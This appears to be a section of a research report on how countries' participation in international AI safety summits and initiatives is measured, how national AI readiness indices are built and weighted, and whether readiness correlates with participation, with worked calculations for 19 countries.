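There is a good argument for giving a country three-quarters of the credit when it declines to sign. British officials read the text, decided what they thought was wrong with it and gave their reasons in public. That takes more work than signing a finished document, and the refusal is on public record. A rule that gave Britain no credit would treat it like a government that had no involvement with the summit.

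Missing signatures are harder to score when governments don't explain them, as with Israel, which is also in the sample. Giving 3 points for every missing signature would reward absence, while giving them only when a government explains itself would favor governments with active press offices. The second option seems better, provided that the scorer records the explanation.

Giving credit for refusing makes little difference in practice. Without that credit, Britain would have lost at most about 0.6 points and dropped no lower than sixth, and France would very probably have come first. Giving two memberships most of the weight matters far more, although it looks much less controversial.

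A low score can also reflect other countries' decisions. Taiwan is not a UN member, and many international bodies do not admit it. Schwab and colleagues keep its score of 0.00 because it reflects a real limit on Taiwan's political standing, not missing data. That is reasonable for measuring participation, but the zero is not evidence that Taiwan lacks interest.

The three measures give very different results for Peru. It took part in the OECD principles and the Council of Europe negotiations, two of the seven initiatives on the Advisory Body's list. It has no ticks in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, and Schwab and colleagues score it 4.97 out of 10. Each result follows from its measure's own rules, so a claim that Peru "participates" or "doesn't participate" means little unless it says which measure was used.

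### What the counts leave out

Under the counting rule used by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, China and Kenya each took part in two of the seven initiatives. China took part in the G20 principles and Bletchley, and Kenya in Bletchley and Seoul. Few people would say the two countries carry the same weight in AI safety. The Advisory Body notes that representation is uneven even among the leading AI nations, but a count of memberships can't show what a country would contribute to a meeting or what the others would lose if it were absent.

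The counts also do not record the size or skill of a delegation, so a minister with a team of lawyers and engineers counts the same as a single diplomat. They omit speaking time too, which would be awkward to add because a G77 member that stays silent while Uruguay presents the bloc's position may be better represented than a country that speaks for three minutes in its own name.

Drafting is probably the most serious omission. In a count of signatures, countries that joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit count as much as India, which led the drafting. Of the Advisory Body's seven items, only the Council of Europe group includes countries for taking part in negotiations, and it still counts a delegation that proposed ten amendments the same as one that proposed none.

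The Advisory Body observes that the agendas of major initiatives give little space to subjects that matter most in some regions, such as access to computing power, control of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. It takes this as a sign that those regions are underrepresented. A researcher could test this by listing what each government asked for before a summit and checking which requests appeared in the programme. That would take far longer than counting signatures, and many governments never publish their requests.

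Counts of countries also don't measure participation by people outside government. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds that hosts have gradually opened the summits to more researchers and civil society groups, but that these groups still have limited ability to shape the agenda or the outcome. A rise in the number of participants therefore wouldn't show whether they had gained influence.

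Counting documents instead of meetings is also an unreliable way to measure participation. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) collects 734 AI policy instruments, including laws, strategies and voluntary commitments, from 78 countries and regional organisations. The United States has 131, Britain has 50 and all of sub-Saharan Africa has 15. The institute describes the growth in poorer countries as rising participation, but most of these instruments are domestic, and some come from companies or non-profits. A country could publish dozens of them without attending any international meetings. The institute warns that governments differ in how openly they publish policies, so some of the gap between countries may reflect missing documents.

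The Network's joint-testing reports are the closest thing to a useful record of participation, because they often name the institute that led a strand, ran a model, wrote new tasks or marked answers. These details allowed Adan and colleagues to distinguish Singapore's role from Canada's, although both belong to the same group. Summit hosts could similarly publish successive drafts that name the delegation behind each change, though some governments would then probably make their requests privately.

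## What do national AI readiness indices measure?

A readiness index scores or ranks countries on how prepared they are to use or govern AI. The publisher combines dozens of facts about each country, such as its laws, computing power, skills and online public services. These indices mostly describe conditions within a country, unlike counts of participation, which record what governments do internationally.

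The best-known indices measure little that relates to the safety of frontier models. The main exception is a World Internet Conference assessment from November 2026, which covers only 24 countries.

### How a composite index works

Most readiness indices are composite indices, which turn several indicators into a single number. As Rost explains in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have a ten-step checklist for building one. The main steps are choosing indicators, filling gaps in the data, rescaling the figures, weighting them and adding them up.

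Suppose a publisher compares three invented countries on two indicators: the share of people who are online and the number of officials who can test AI models. Adding a percentage to a head count would make no sense, so the publisher first puts both on a scale from 0 to 100, often with the min-max formula:

score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's own figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures among the countries in the index.

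| Country | People online | Officials who can test AI | Score for people online | Score for testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvania | 90% | 6 | 100 | 30 |
| Belmar | 60% | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Corvia | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, Belmar ranks above Arvania by 70 points to 65. If the publisher decides that internet access matters more and gives it 60% of the weight, Arvania scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72 and Belmar scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64. Arvania ranks higher whenever internet access gets more than about 54% of the weight, even if nothing has changed in either country.

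Some publishers rescale by rank instead. If there are N countries, the one in place r gets:

score = 100 × (N − r) / (N − 1)

First place scores 100 and last place 0, with equal steps in between. Arvania and Belmar each have one first place and one second place, so with equal weights they tie at 75. Belmar has more than three times as many testers as Arvania, but a lead of one tester would have given it the same score.

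Ranks are safer than min-max scores when one country is far ahead of the others, as the United States is in computing power. If a fourth country with ordinary internet use and 200 testers joined the index, Belmar's min-max score for testers would fall from 100 to 10 and Arvania's from 30 to 3. The new country's entry alone would put Arvania ahead of Belmar, by 51.5 to 25 with equal weights.

Missing data can have just as large an effect. Arvania's true total in the original three-country index is 65. If nobody knew how many testers it had and the publisher entered zero, its total would fall to 50. If the publisher instead used the average of the other two countries, the total would rise to 75, enough to beat Belmar.

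Adding scores together also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Arvania would still get half marks if it had no testers at all, which is a serious flaw in an index meant to show which countries could find a dangerous fault in a model.

### The main indices and their purposes

The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the index with the widest coverage, the Government AI Readiness Index. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank all 193 UN members, Taiwan and Palestine. The index's six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as its latest in late October 2026.

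Ranks in this index can change after publication. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the ranks from the edition first published in December 2025, which put the Philippines 49th, behind Indonesia at 42nd. Those ranks were wrong, and the corrected version from January 2026 puts the Philippines 43rd, ahead of Indonesia at 46th. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel et al., 2023) also received minor corrections two weeks after it was first published.

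Comparing one year with another is even harder because the method can change. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, which Iida and colleagues attribute to growing evidence of its capabilities. But some of the rise may come from changes they made to the index for 2025. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one measures how far it can harness AI to benefit the public. The number of indicators also increased from 40 to 69.

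The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores the economies of 174 countries on digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. Much of the data is not specific to AI. The regulation score, for example, includes a general measure of government effectiveness.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures a country's AI activity, such as research, investment and new models. Users can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

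Two other indices deal more directly with governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition, to help governments find gaps in how they govern AI. The *Global Index for AI Safety* is an offshoot of the same project. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers human rights, and its publisher recruited researchers in the countries assessed to collect the evidence.

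UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology produces a national report rather than a ranking. A government works through a long list of questions with UNESCO and local experts, who then write the report and make recommendations. The aim is to help the country carry out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Such a report is probably more useful to a ministry than a global rank, but outsiders can't easily use the reports to compare countries.

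| Index | Countries | Structure | Content closest to frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 195 | 6 pillars, 69 indicators | Preparing for new security risks, as part of one pillar |
| AI Preparedness Index | 174 | 4 areas | None |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024 | 36 | 8 pillars, 42 indicators | Research papers on responsible AI |
| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 | 4 pillars, 43 indicators | Exposure to AI risks |
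| Global Index on Responsible AI 2024 | 138 | 19 topics | Safety, accuracy and reliability, as one topic |
| UNESCO Readiness Assessment Methodology | No fixed list | 5 dimensions | General questions on AI law and ethics |

None of these indices is designed to measure a government's ability to test whether a new model could help with biological weapons, or to persuade the developer to delay its release. Oxford Insights' resilience pillar comes closest, but it combines security with the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. Iceland scores slightly higher on this pillar than Singapore (76.5 against 76.4), although Singapore helps lead the Network's joint tests and Iceland is not a member.

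This is a gap in what people measure, even though there are many indices. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine, and more have appeared since. The OECD has an index of 28 indicators that measures how its members carry out its AI recommendation. Rost's index measures how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that an AI system could be sentient. Britain scores highest, with 49 points out of 100.

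### The 2026 assessment of frontier AI governance

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes much closer to the subject. It assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, excluding military uses. Its publisher, an international organisation based in Beijing, plans to release a report in this series every year.

Qiao Qian, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Many contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Others came from bodies such as the British Standards Institution, Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. But all eleven members of the writing group work at Chinese institutions or for the Conference. Six also helped write the AGILE Index.

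The study looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, 3,120 answers in all. One question is whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. Another is whether a domestic institution has published red-team results for a particular model, meaning the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The study counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and actions that governments and others had taken since the start of 2024.

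They then sorted the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The tier depends on which conditions a country meets, not on its total number of yes answers. To get an A for incident reporting, for example, a country must have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of officials dealing with a real incident. A country with only the channel gets a B. S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

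The 22 indicators belong to six dimensions. The table gives the main results for each, as the share of the 24 countries in tier S or A.

| Dimension | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds. Laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half. Red-teaming and system tests: under 40%. Control over deployment: about a fifth |
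| Verification and compliance | Independent checks: more than 40%. Incident reporting: about a quarter |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | Spotting and tracking risks: about two-thirds. Responding to incidents: about 40% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Permissions and responsibility for AI agents: about a third. Legal duties of developers, users and others: about a quarter |
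| Coordinated governance and capacity building | Taking part in international bodies: more than half. Sharing risk information and joint exercises: under 30% |

Countries score highest on institutions, and accountability is among their weakest dimensions. Governments have been quicker to set up bodies and adopt standards than to test models, handle incidents or restrict systems already in use. Only about five of the 24 governments have relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

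The paper links a selection of five of the 22 indicators to catastrophic risks. These cover safety research, red-teaming, deployment control, independent checks, and the sharing of risk information across borders. Fewer than half of the countries appear to have relatively stable arrangements for any of the five. Many of the other indicators are about AI in general. For example, a national programme to teach the public about AI counts towards one of them.

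#### Results by income

The sample has 13 high-income countries and eight upper-middle-income ones, including Brazil, China and South Africa. The last group, which combines lower-middle- and low-income countries, has only Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

High-income countries are much better prepared overall than upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group, which are at a similar level. The gap is especially wide in safety research, evaluation and specialised bodies. Upper-middle-income countries most need to improve accountability and international coordination. The poorest group is weakest in technical safety and accountability.

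Three countries are too few to support any conclusion about poor countries in general. Most dimensions have four indicators, so the group's result in each comes from only 12 tier decisions, and changing one decision would move the result by about eight percentage points. India, with its own safety institute and large technology industry, also has little in common with Ethiopia. The paper rightly warns against applying its findings to countries outside the sample, which includes every country in the testing Network except Kenya.

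#### How much weight can the tiers bear?

The assessment has no overall scores or ranking, and it states that an arrangement may exist even where no evidence of one was found. A country usually needs a record of action to reach the top tiers. These three choices make the assessment more careful than most indices.

The tier rules still have some odd effects. On laws and policies, a country can get an A if its parliament has received an AI bill and a regulator has opened one investigation into an AI product, while a country with a binding AI law in force but no investigations or penalties gets a B. On deployment control, a country can't get an A unless an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, even if the country's rules prevented the problems that would call for such action.

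A country's results also depend on whose actions are counted. Each country gets credit for what its companies and universities publish, including safety test results and descriptions of how they control access to a model. These publications are useful, but a country without a large AI industry will have fewer of them, however good its government is. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can raise the results of three of the 13 high-income countries.

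These tiers also count joining international bodies and joint tests as readiness, so anyone using the tiers to check whether readiness correlates with participation would first have to remove that indicator.

### Missing data and African universities

African countries have had particular reason to distrust readiness scores. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2022 edition of Oxford Insights' index, which covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, far more than rival indices. Its open data indicator used a source with figures for only 23 African states. The index gave countries without figures a zero, as if they had no open data.

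Diallo and colleagues found a similar problem with university rankings. The index measured the quality of engineering education with the QS World University Rankings, which list about 1,500 universities. The only African universities listed were in South Africa and Egypt. Another ranking, which relies more on metrics than on surveys of academics, included universities from five African countries in its top 1,000.

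A country with no university in the top 1,500 may have fewer highly trained engineers for frontier research, but a university can train good engineers and civil servants without an international reputation. A count of recent graduates would be closer to what the indicator is meant to measure.

The reply on missing data is stronger, because the publisher, Oxford Insights, changed its method. According to *Data Critique*, a university class project on the 2024 edition, it filled most gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This is fairer than scoring a gap as zero, though it makes an unusual country look typical of its group. The method didn't always work for 11 countries, including the United States, because no other country in the group had the data either. The 2024 edition still used QS rankings.

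That edition also left out seven places with data for fewer than half of the indicators, including North Korea and Tuvalu. The 2025 edition ranks all seven, so Iida and colleagues either found much more data or accepted countries with less of it.

Eighteen countries, eight of them African, still score exactly zero for policy capacity in 2025. Some of these governments may have no AI policy, but the published table doesn't distinguish them from governments whose policies the index missed. Diallo and colleagues point out that Stanford's 2021 AI Index missed the AI strategies that Mauritius and Egypt had already published, and credited only Kenya and Tunisia among African countries with announcing one.

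Poor data can also make a country look better prepared than it is. Mauritius ranked highest among African countries in the 2022 index and scored fairly well on data and infrastructure. But when Diallo and colleagues read its data policies, they found weaknesses in its regulation that the score did not reflect.

### Arbitrary weights

Index publishers rarely have a strong reason for the exact weights they choose. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) studied the Global AI Index, in which the British news company Tortoise Media ranked 62 countries. Tortoise based its weights on how comprehensive each data source was, which is a sensible way to judge data but has little to do with how much each subject matters.

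The ranks in Oxford Insights' latest index also depend on how its six pillars are weighted. By this report's calculation, a plain average of the published pillar scores would lift Denmark from 11th place to 5th and Estonia from 21st to 14th, and drop China from 8th to 12th. The United States, France and Britain would remain the top three. A difference of five or six places may therefore not mean much, though a large lead can persist when the weights change.

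Overlapping indicators distort the weights further. If broadband and computing power usually rise together, a weighted sum partly counts the same thing twice. Campello and colleagues use a formula called the Choquet integral to reduce this. For three equally important indicators a, b and c, with a fairly strong overlap between a and b, it could look like this:

score = max(a, b) / 2 + (a + b) / 12 + c / 3

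A country that scores 80, 80 and 20 and one that scores 80, 20 and 80 both have an ordinary average of 60. The formula also gives the first country 60, but it gives the second 75, because its low score on b has little effect when b mostly repeats a.

Defenders of simple weights can answer that a formula like this is hard to explain to a minister, and that somebody still has to choose how important each indicator is. No set of weights is neutral, including equal ones. Campello and colleagues offer a good solution, which is to run the index with many random sets of weights and record how often each country lands in each place. A publisher could then report that a country is "probably between 8th and 14th", which would be more accurate than a single rank.

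### Publishers' own interests

Publishers may favour what their own country does well, even without meaning to. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, released a governance index in July 2026 that ranked China second in the world. The center's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) praises China for balanced growth and responsible governance. In the British index, Britain is third and China eighth.

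The two indices measure different things and both rank the United States first, so neither result proves bias. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that their index probably understates China, because data on Chinese government projects is hard to get from outside the country. The fairest test is whether outsiders can check the evidence behind each score, and Oxford Insights lets people download its full dataset.

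Money is a less obvious source of bias than nationality. Oxford Insights earns its income by advising governments, so its index compares potential clients. The company also invites governments to submit evidence of their work. This probably fills some gaps, but a well-staffed ministry can submit a lot of evidence, while an overworked one may submit none and look less prepared than it is.

### Credit for documents over practice

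A strategy is easy to find and score, whether or not anyone follows it. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) notes that written plans don't automatically lead to results, so it draws on the experience of public servants. Public First's *Methodology* describes an online survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, with roughly 300 in each.

Some of Oxford Insights' scores suggest that policy and practice can differ widely. Uganda scores 12 out of 100 for policy capacity but 71 for public-sector adoption, while Nigeria scores about 81 and 47. An index with only the policy pillar would have ranked Nigeria above Uganda, the reverse of their order for adoption. However, the adoption pillar includes online government services in general, so it doesn't measure AI use alone.

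*How are governments using AI?*, a World Bank survey of 60 economies, found that officials in countries at all income levels were using AI, often informally and before their governments had issued any guidance. An index of official documents would miss most of this use. It would also miss the risk, since there may be nobody checking what those officials type into a chatbot.

Documents do have advantages. Anyone can check them, they exist for far more than ten countries, and a law can give a regulator powers it would otherwise lack. Survey answers can also be wrong, because public servants may not know what their government does elsewhere or may give the answer they think their employer wants.

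The most useful evidence on frontier safety would be a recent test. A safety institute created by decree may still have no computing power of its own. Instead of counting the decree, an index could record whether the institute has evaluated a named model in the past year, what it found, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The World Internet Conference's question about published red-team results covers part of this, but a company's results count as much as a government's.

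## Do better-prepared countries take part more?

Better-prepared countries probably do take part more, but the link is weak, and nobody has shown that preparation causes participation. Few published studies have tested this, and none appears to have compared readiness scores with records of participation in summits, agreements and joint tests for most of the world's countries.

The closest study looks at readiness and state capacity. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, 2026) compared five national measures, including the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, across about 149 countries. The five agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.93. Better-prepared countries also scored higher on measures of governance and diplomatic capacity.

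Those outcomes come mainly from a UN index of online government and a measure of how far citizens can take part in policy online, so a government could score well on them without taking part in AI safety diplomacy. The UN index is also one of the five readiness measures, so some of the association comes from using the same index on both sides, although the study includes checks for this overlap.

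Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also compared each country with itself from 2019 to 2023, which removes the effect of anything that stays fixed, such as its location. They tested whether higher readiness in one year was followed by better results the next, and whether results improved after a country adopted its first national AI strategy. Both effects were small and statistically uncertain. They therefore treat readiness as a sign of what a country might be able to do later, and don't claim that it drives diplomatic influence now.

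### A worked example with 19 countries

Schwab and colleagues published scores that allow a small direct test. Their score for "democracy and AI governance infrastructure" is close to a readiness index. It averages up to seven items: the status of a country's AI regulator or safety institute, its general AI law, its rank in the Oxford Insights index, the IMF index, a corruption index, and two indices of democratic values and AI. Their participation score averages two memberships and a summit score.

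| Country | Readiness | Participation | Place for readiness | Place for participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.33 | 8.69 | 1 | 5= |
| France | 7.85 | 9.24 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 7.78 | 8.71 | 3 | 4 |
| Germany | 7.68 | 8.57 | 4 | 7= |
| United Kingdom | 7.18 | 9.29 | 5 | 1 |
| Canada | 6.94 | 8.93 | 6 | 3 |
| Australia | 6.77 | 8.57 | 7 | 7= |
| Singapore | 6.62 | 7.70 | 8 | 12 |
| South Africa | 6.52 | 0.33 | 9 | 18 |
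| Taiwan | 5.74 | 0.00 | 10 | 19 |
| Switzerland | 5.51 | 8.51 | 11 | 9 |
| Chile | 5.32 | 8.10 | 12 | 10 |
| Israel | 5.22 | 7.74 | 13 | 11 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.08 | 1.07 | 14 | 17 |
| Brazil | 4.84 | 5.52 | 15 | 13 |
| India | 4.64 | 8.69 | 16 | 5= |
| Peru | 4.59 | 4.97 | 17 | 15 |
| Nigeria | 4.20 | 5.08 | 18 | 14 |
| Kenya | 3.17 | 4.82 | 19 | 16 |

The eight best-prepared countries all score at least 7.70 for participation. Of the five least prepared, only India scores above 6.

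There are two common ways to put a number on this pattern. All the correlations below are this report's own calculations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points on a chart of the two scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a country's readiness, y is its participation, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages (6.00 and 6.55). For the 19 countries, r = 33.56 / √(37.02 × 171.71) = 0.42.

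Spearman's rank correlation uses only the countries' places. If d is the difference between a country's two places and n is the number of countries, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 401) / 6,840 = 0.65

The rank correlation is higher than Pearson's correlation because three countries have participation scores close to zero. Scores that far from the average strongly affect Pearson's correlation, but in a ranking they are only the last three places.

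With 19 countries, both figures are imprecise. Schwab and colleagues picked the countries for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, not at random. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% range for the Pearson correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.73, or from no link to a strong one.

### South Africa's two scores

South Africa is the exception that most weakens the pattern, so its scores need the closest check. Its participation score of 0.33 looks low but broadly right. It signed only the Paris text of the four summit texts, and it doesn't belong to the Global Partnership on AI. It also isn't on the October 2025 list of Hiroshima Process Friends Group members in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025).

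Averaging only the summit where it was active would raise the score to just 1.33 or so.

The likely reason is that South Africa works through other venues. Okolo and Raji point to the AI initiative it formed while leading the G20, which the participation score doesn't count. A South African ambassador will also co-chair the UN's 2027 Dialogue.

South Africa's readiness score of 6.52 is much harder to accept. Schwab and colleagues found that South Africa was the only one of twenty jurisdictions with no provisions in any of the four areas they mapped, such as evaluating models or reporting serious incidents. Kenya, which has an AI bill before parliament, gets less than half South Africa's score. Yet iAfrica reports that Kenya ranked 65th in the 2025 Oxford Insights index, two places above South Africa.

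Some of the arithmetic can be reconstructed. South Africa's rank of 67th out of 195 converts to 6.6 out of 10. MISA's *AI Report on Southern Africa* gives it 8 out of 12 on one of the democracy indices for 2022, which converts to 6.7 out of 10. If South Africa scored zero for both an AI regulator and a general AI law, the other three items would need to average 10.8 for all seven to average 6.52, but the maximum is 10. If it scored 2 each for a proposed regulator and a law that the government has only signalled, the other three would still need to average 9.5.

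Schwab and colleagues divide by five, six or seven, depending on the country, so they may have left the two missing items out of South Africa's average instead of counting them as zeros. Counting both as zeros would cut its readiness score from 6.52 to 4.66. If they did leave missing items out, a country could lower its average by introducing an AI bill, because the bill would score 4 points on an item that had previously been excluded.

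### The other exceptions

The United Arab Emirates' low participation score is mostly due to a coding error. Schwab and colleagues count sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions as Friends of the Hiroshima Process, and judging by the scores, the UAE isn't one of them. But The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024) reported its selection in May 2024, and the Japanese ministry's list includes it. Adding the missing 10 points raises its participation score from 1.07 to 4.40. The UAE also signed all four summit texts, most recently the one reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

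Taiwan's zero reflects its exclusion from many international bodies. It published a framework for classifying AI risks in July 2026, but such preparation won't win it membership, so Taiwan is poor evidence on whether readiness leads governments to take part.

India has the opposite pattern, with readiness of 4.64 and participation of 8.69. It belongs to both groups, signed all four texts and hosted the New Delhi summit. It also co-hosted the Paris summit, according to *AI Diplomacy* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The readiness score depends partly on average conditions, such as digital skills and perceived corruption, while diplomacy depends more on totals, such as the number of capable diplomats and engineers. A country of more than a billion people can have plenty of both despite poor average internet access.

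Kenya ranks last for readiness and only 16th for participation, so it is less of an exception than it first appears. Its participation score is 4.82 because it is in the Friends Group and signed every summit text. Its readiness score of 3.17 may be too low. Kenya's Oxford Insights ranking alone converts to 6.7, so if Schwab and colleagues used all seven items, the other six would average only 2.6.

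### What the corrections change

Leaving out South Africa, Taiwan and the UAE raises the Pearson correlation to 0.78, but removing the countries that fit a pattern worst nearly always makes the pattern look stronger. It is fairer to correct the UAE's entry, remove Taiwan for the reason given, and show the result with both possible scores for South Africa.

| Version | Countries | Pearson | Rank |
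|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 19 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| UAE corrected | 19 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| UAE corrected, no Taiwan | 18 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| The same, with South Africa's readiness at 4.66 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| No South Africa, Taiwan or UAE | 16 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Correcting the UAE's data barely changes the result, because its readiness is below average and its low participation already fitted the pattern. South Africa's readiness affects the result much more. The table suggests a moderate correlation between readiness and participation, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

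The link between readiness and participation also depends on what counts as taking part. Each country's summit score, without the two memberships, can be calculated from the published scores. The Pearson correlation between readiness and this score is only 0.29, or 0.45 without the three exceptions. Much of the link therefore comes from the memberships, especially membership of the Global Partnership on AI, most of whose members are OECD countries.

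### Readiness indices that already count participation

The *Global Index for AI Safety* offers a larger sample of 40 countries, but its overall score partly depends on the number of activities ticked for each country, out of ten. This overlap inflates the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 0.90. The index also gives credit for national safety institutes, most of which governments set up around the summits and the testing Network.

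The strong overall correlation also makes it easy to miss that most of the countries have similar scores. The top twelve score between 40 and 76, and the other 28 score between 16 and 28. Among those 28, the correlation falls to 0.46, even though both measures include participation.

Argentina ranks 13th in the index with 27.9 points but took part in none of the ten activities. Switzerland, which took part in five, ranks 17th with 26.9. A one-point gap means very little, but it is odd that Argentina is ahead at all. The index credits Argentina, but not Switzerland, with a national AI safety institution. Argentina's is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, a police unit that uses AI. The link given as evidence leads to a government announcement about tools against cybercrime, and nothing in the index shows that the unit evaluates advanced models, as the testing Network's institutes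 do.

The scores in Schwab and colleagues' table have the same problem in a milder form. A country earns 10 points for a regulatory body if it has a founding AI safety institute, and none if it has no such body. When seven items count, that difference is worth 1.43 points of readiness. Some countries founded institutes partly to work with the others, so they may be earning readiness points for participation.

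A government can also gain readiness points for international activity in a less visible way, by working with UNESCO. One of the seven items is the index in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which considers whether countries carry out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* credits many poorer countries with progress because they completed UNESCO's readiness assessment.

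None of this makes the indices useless. A country that works with foreign institutes may well be better prepared as a result.

### Is it just money?

Richer countries can pay for both computing power and diplomats, so wealth might explain the link even if readiness has no effect. Schwab and colleagues' table allows a rough check because it includes a score for economic influence, based on population, income per head, foreign investment, AI investment and the spread of AI use. Across the 18 countries with this score (all but Taiwan), and with the UAE corrected, economic influence correlates at 0.74 with readiness and 0.63 with participation.

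A partial correlation estimates how much of a link remains between two things after allowing for a third. With r₁₂ for readiness and participation, r₁₃ for readiness and economic influence, and r₂₃ for participation and economic influence, it is:

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

With correlations of 0.48, 0.74 and 0.63, the partial correlation is about 0.03. On these figures, better-prepared countries take part about as much as others with the same economic influence.

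That result depends on South Africa's readiness score, which is doubtful. Lowering the score to 4.66 changes the partial correlation to 0.37, and removing the country changes it to 0.55. These data therefore can't show whether economic influence explains all of the link or only part of it.

### Invitations and training

Governments don't all get the same chance to take part. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says newer groups involve states according to their status and interests in AI. If organisers invite countries because they have strong AI sectors, better-prepared countries will take part more, even if preparation has no effect on whether governments want to attend.

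Alliances can create a link between readiness and participation, but they can also break it. Japan's foreign ministry describes its AI diplomacy as cooperation with "like-minded countries" and with the Global South. Cambodia and Laos are in the Friends Group, but China, which ranks eighth in the Oxford Insights index, was not on the group's October 2025 list. Low readiness clearly does not explain why China is also outside the testing Network.

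Less-prepared countries may even take part more than better-prepared ones in groups that exist to offer help, because they have the most to gain. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that representatives of around 100 states took part in a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which it discusses alongside China's diplomacy. A measure of participation that counted the G7's Hiroshima Process but not this group would make readiness look more important than one that counted both.

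Taking part can also make a country better prepared. When the Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, the World Bank announced an AI academy to train people in the Global South and elsewhere, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That same week, Japan's foreign ministry hosted AI policymakers from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Five of those seven countries were in the group by October 2025, and Brazil attended the meeting as an observer.

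If one of these officials went home and drafted a national AI strategy, and the country's readiness score rose the next year, a comparison made then would show a well-prepared country that takes part, even though it took part before it was well prepared. Kenya's staff presumably also gained skills by taking part, since they wrote and marked tasks for the joint tests.

### How to find out

A better test would compare countries' readiness scores from before the 2023 Bletchley summit with their participation afterwards. It should cover every UN member and Taiwan, including the many poor countries missing from both tables, and exclude institutes and international activities from the readiness scores. It should also control for income, population, region and alliances. Two people should code each country separately, because a single missed membership lowered the UAE's score by more than three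 points.

The most useful missing data are the invitation lists, which would show which governments stayed away and which were never invited. Researchers could also analyse forums open to every country separately from those that require an invitation. They could start with UN resolutions, which any member state can co-sponsor. Japan's foreign ministry counts 123 co-sponsors for the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024 and 145 for another that July. If readiness makes governments more willing to take part, it should predict participation in open forums too. If it predicts participation only in invitation-only forums, the organisers' choices are a more likely explanation.

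To test whether participation builds capacity, researchers need to follow countries after they join an initiative. The Friends Group, for example, grew from 58 members in October 2025 to 66 in March 2026, and researchers could compare the new members' readiness over the next few years with that of similar countries that stayed out. But governments that were already improving may have been more likely to join, so even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Researchers could get a clearer answer from a training programme with more applicants than places if the organisers allocated the places by lot.

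## Does taking part give a country influence?

Taking part gives a country influence mainly when its officials do work that other governments rely on, such as hosting a summit, writing a first draft or running a test. Signing a finished text gives a country almost no influence. A few governments have great influence without taking part, because they control AI models, chips or access to a large market.

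Governments seldom publish the drafts and requests that would show what a country changed, so most answers are estimates.

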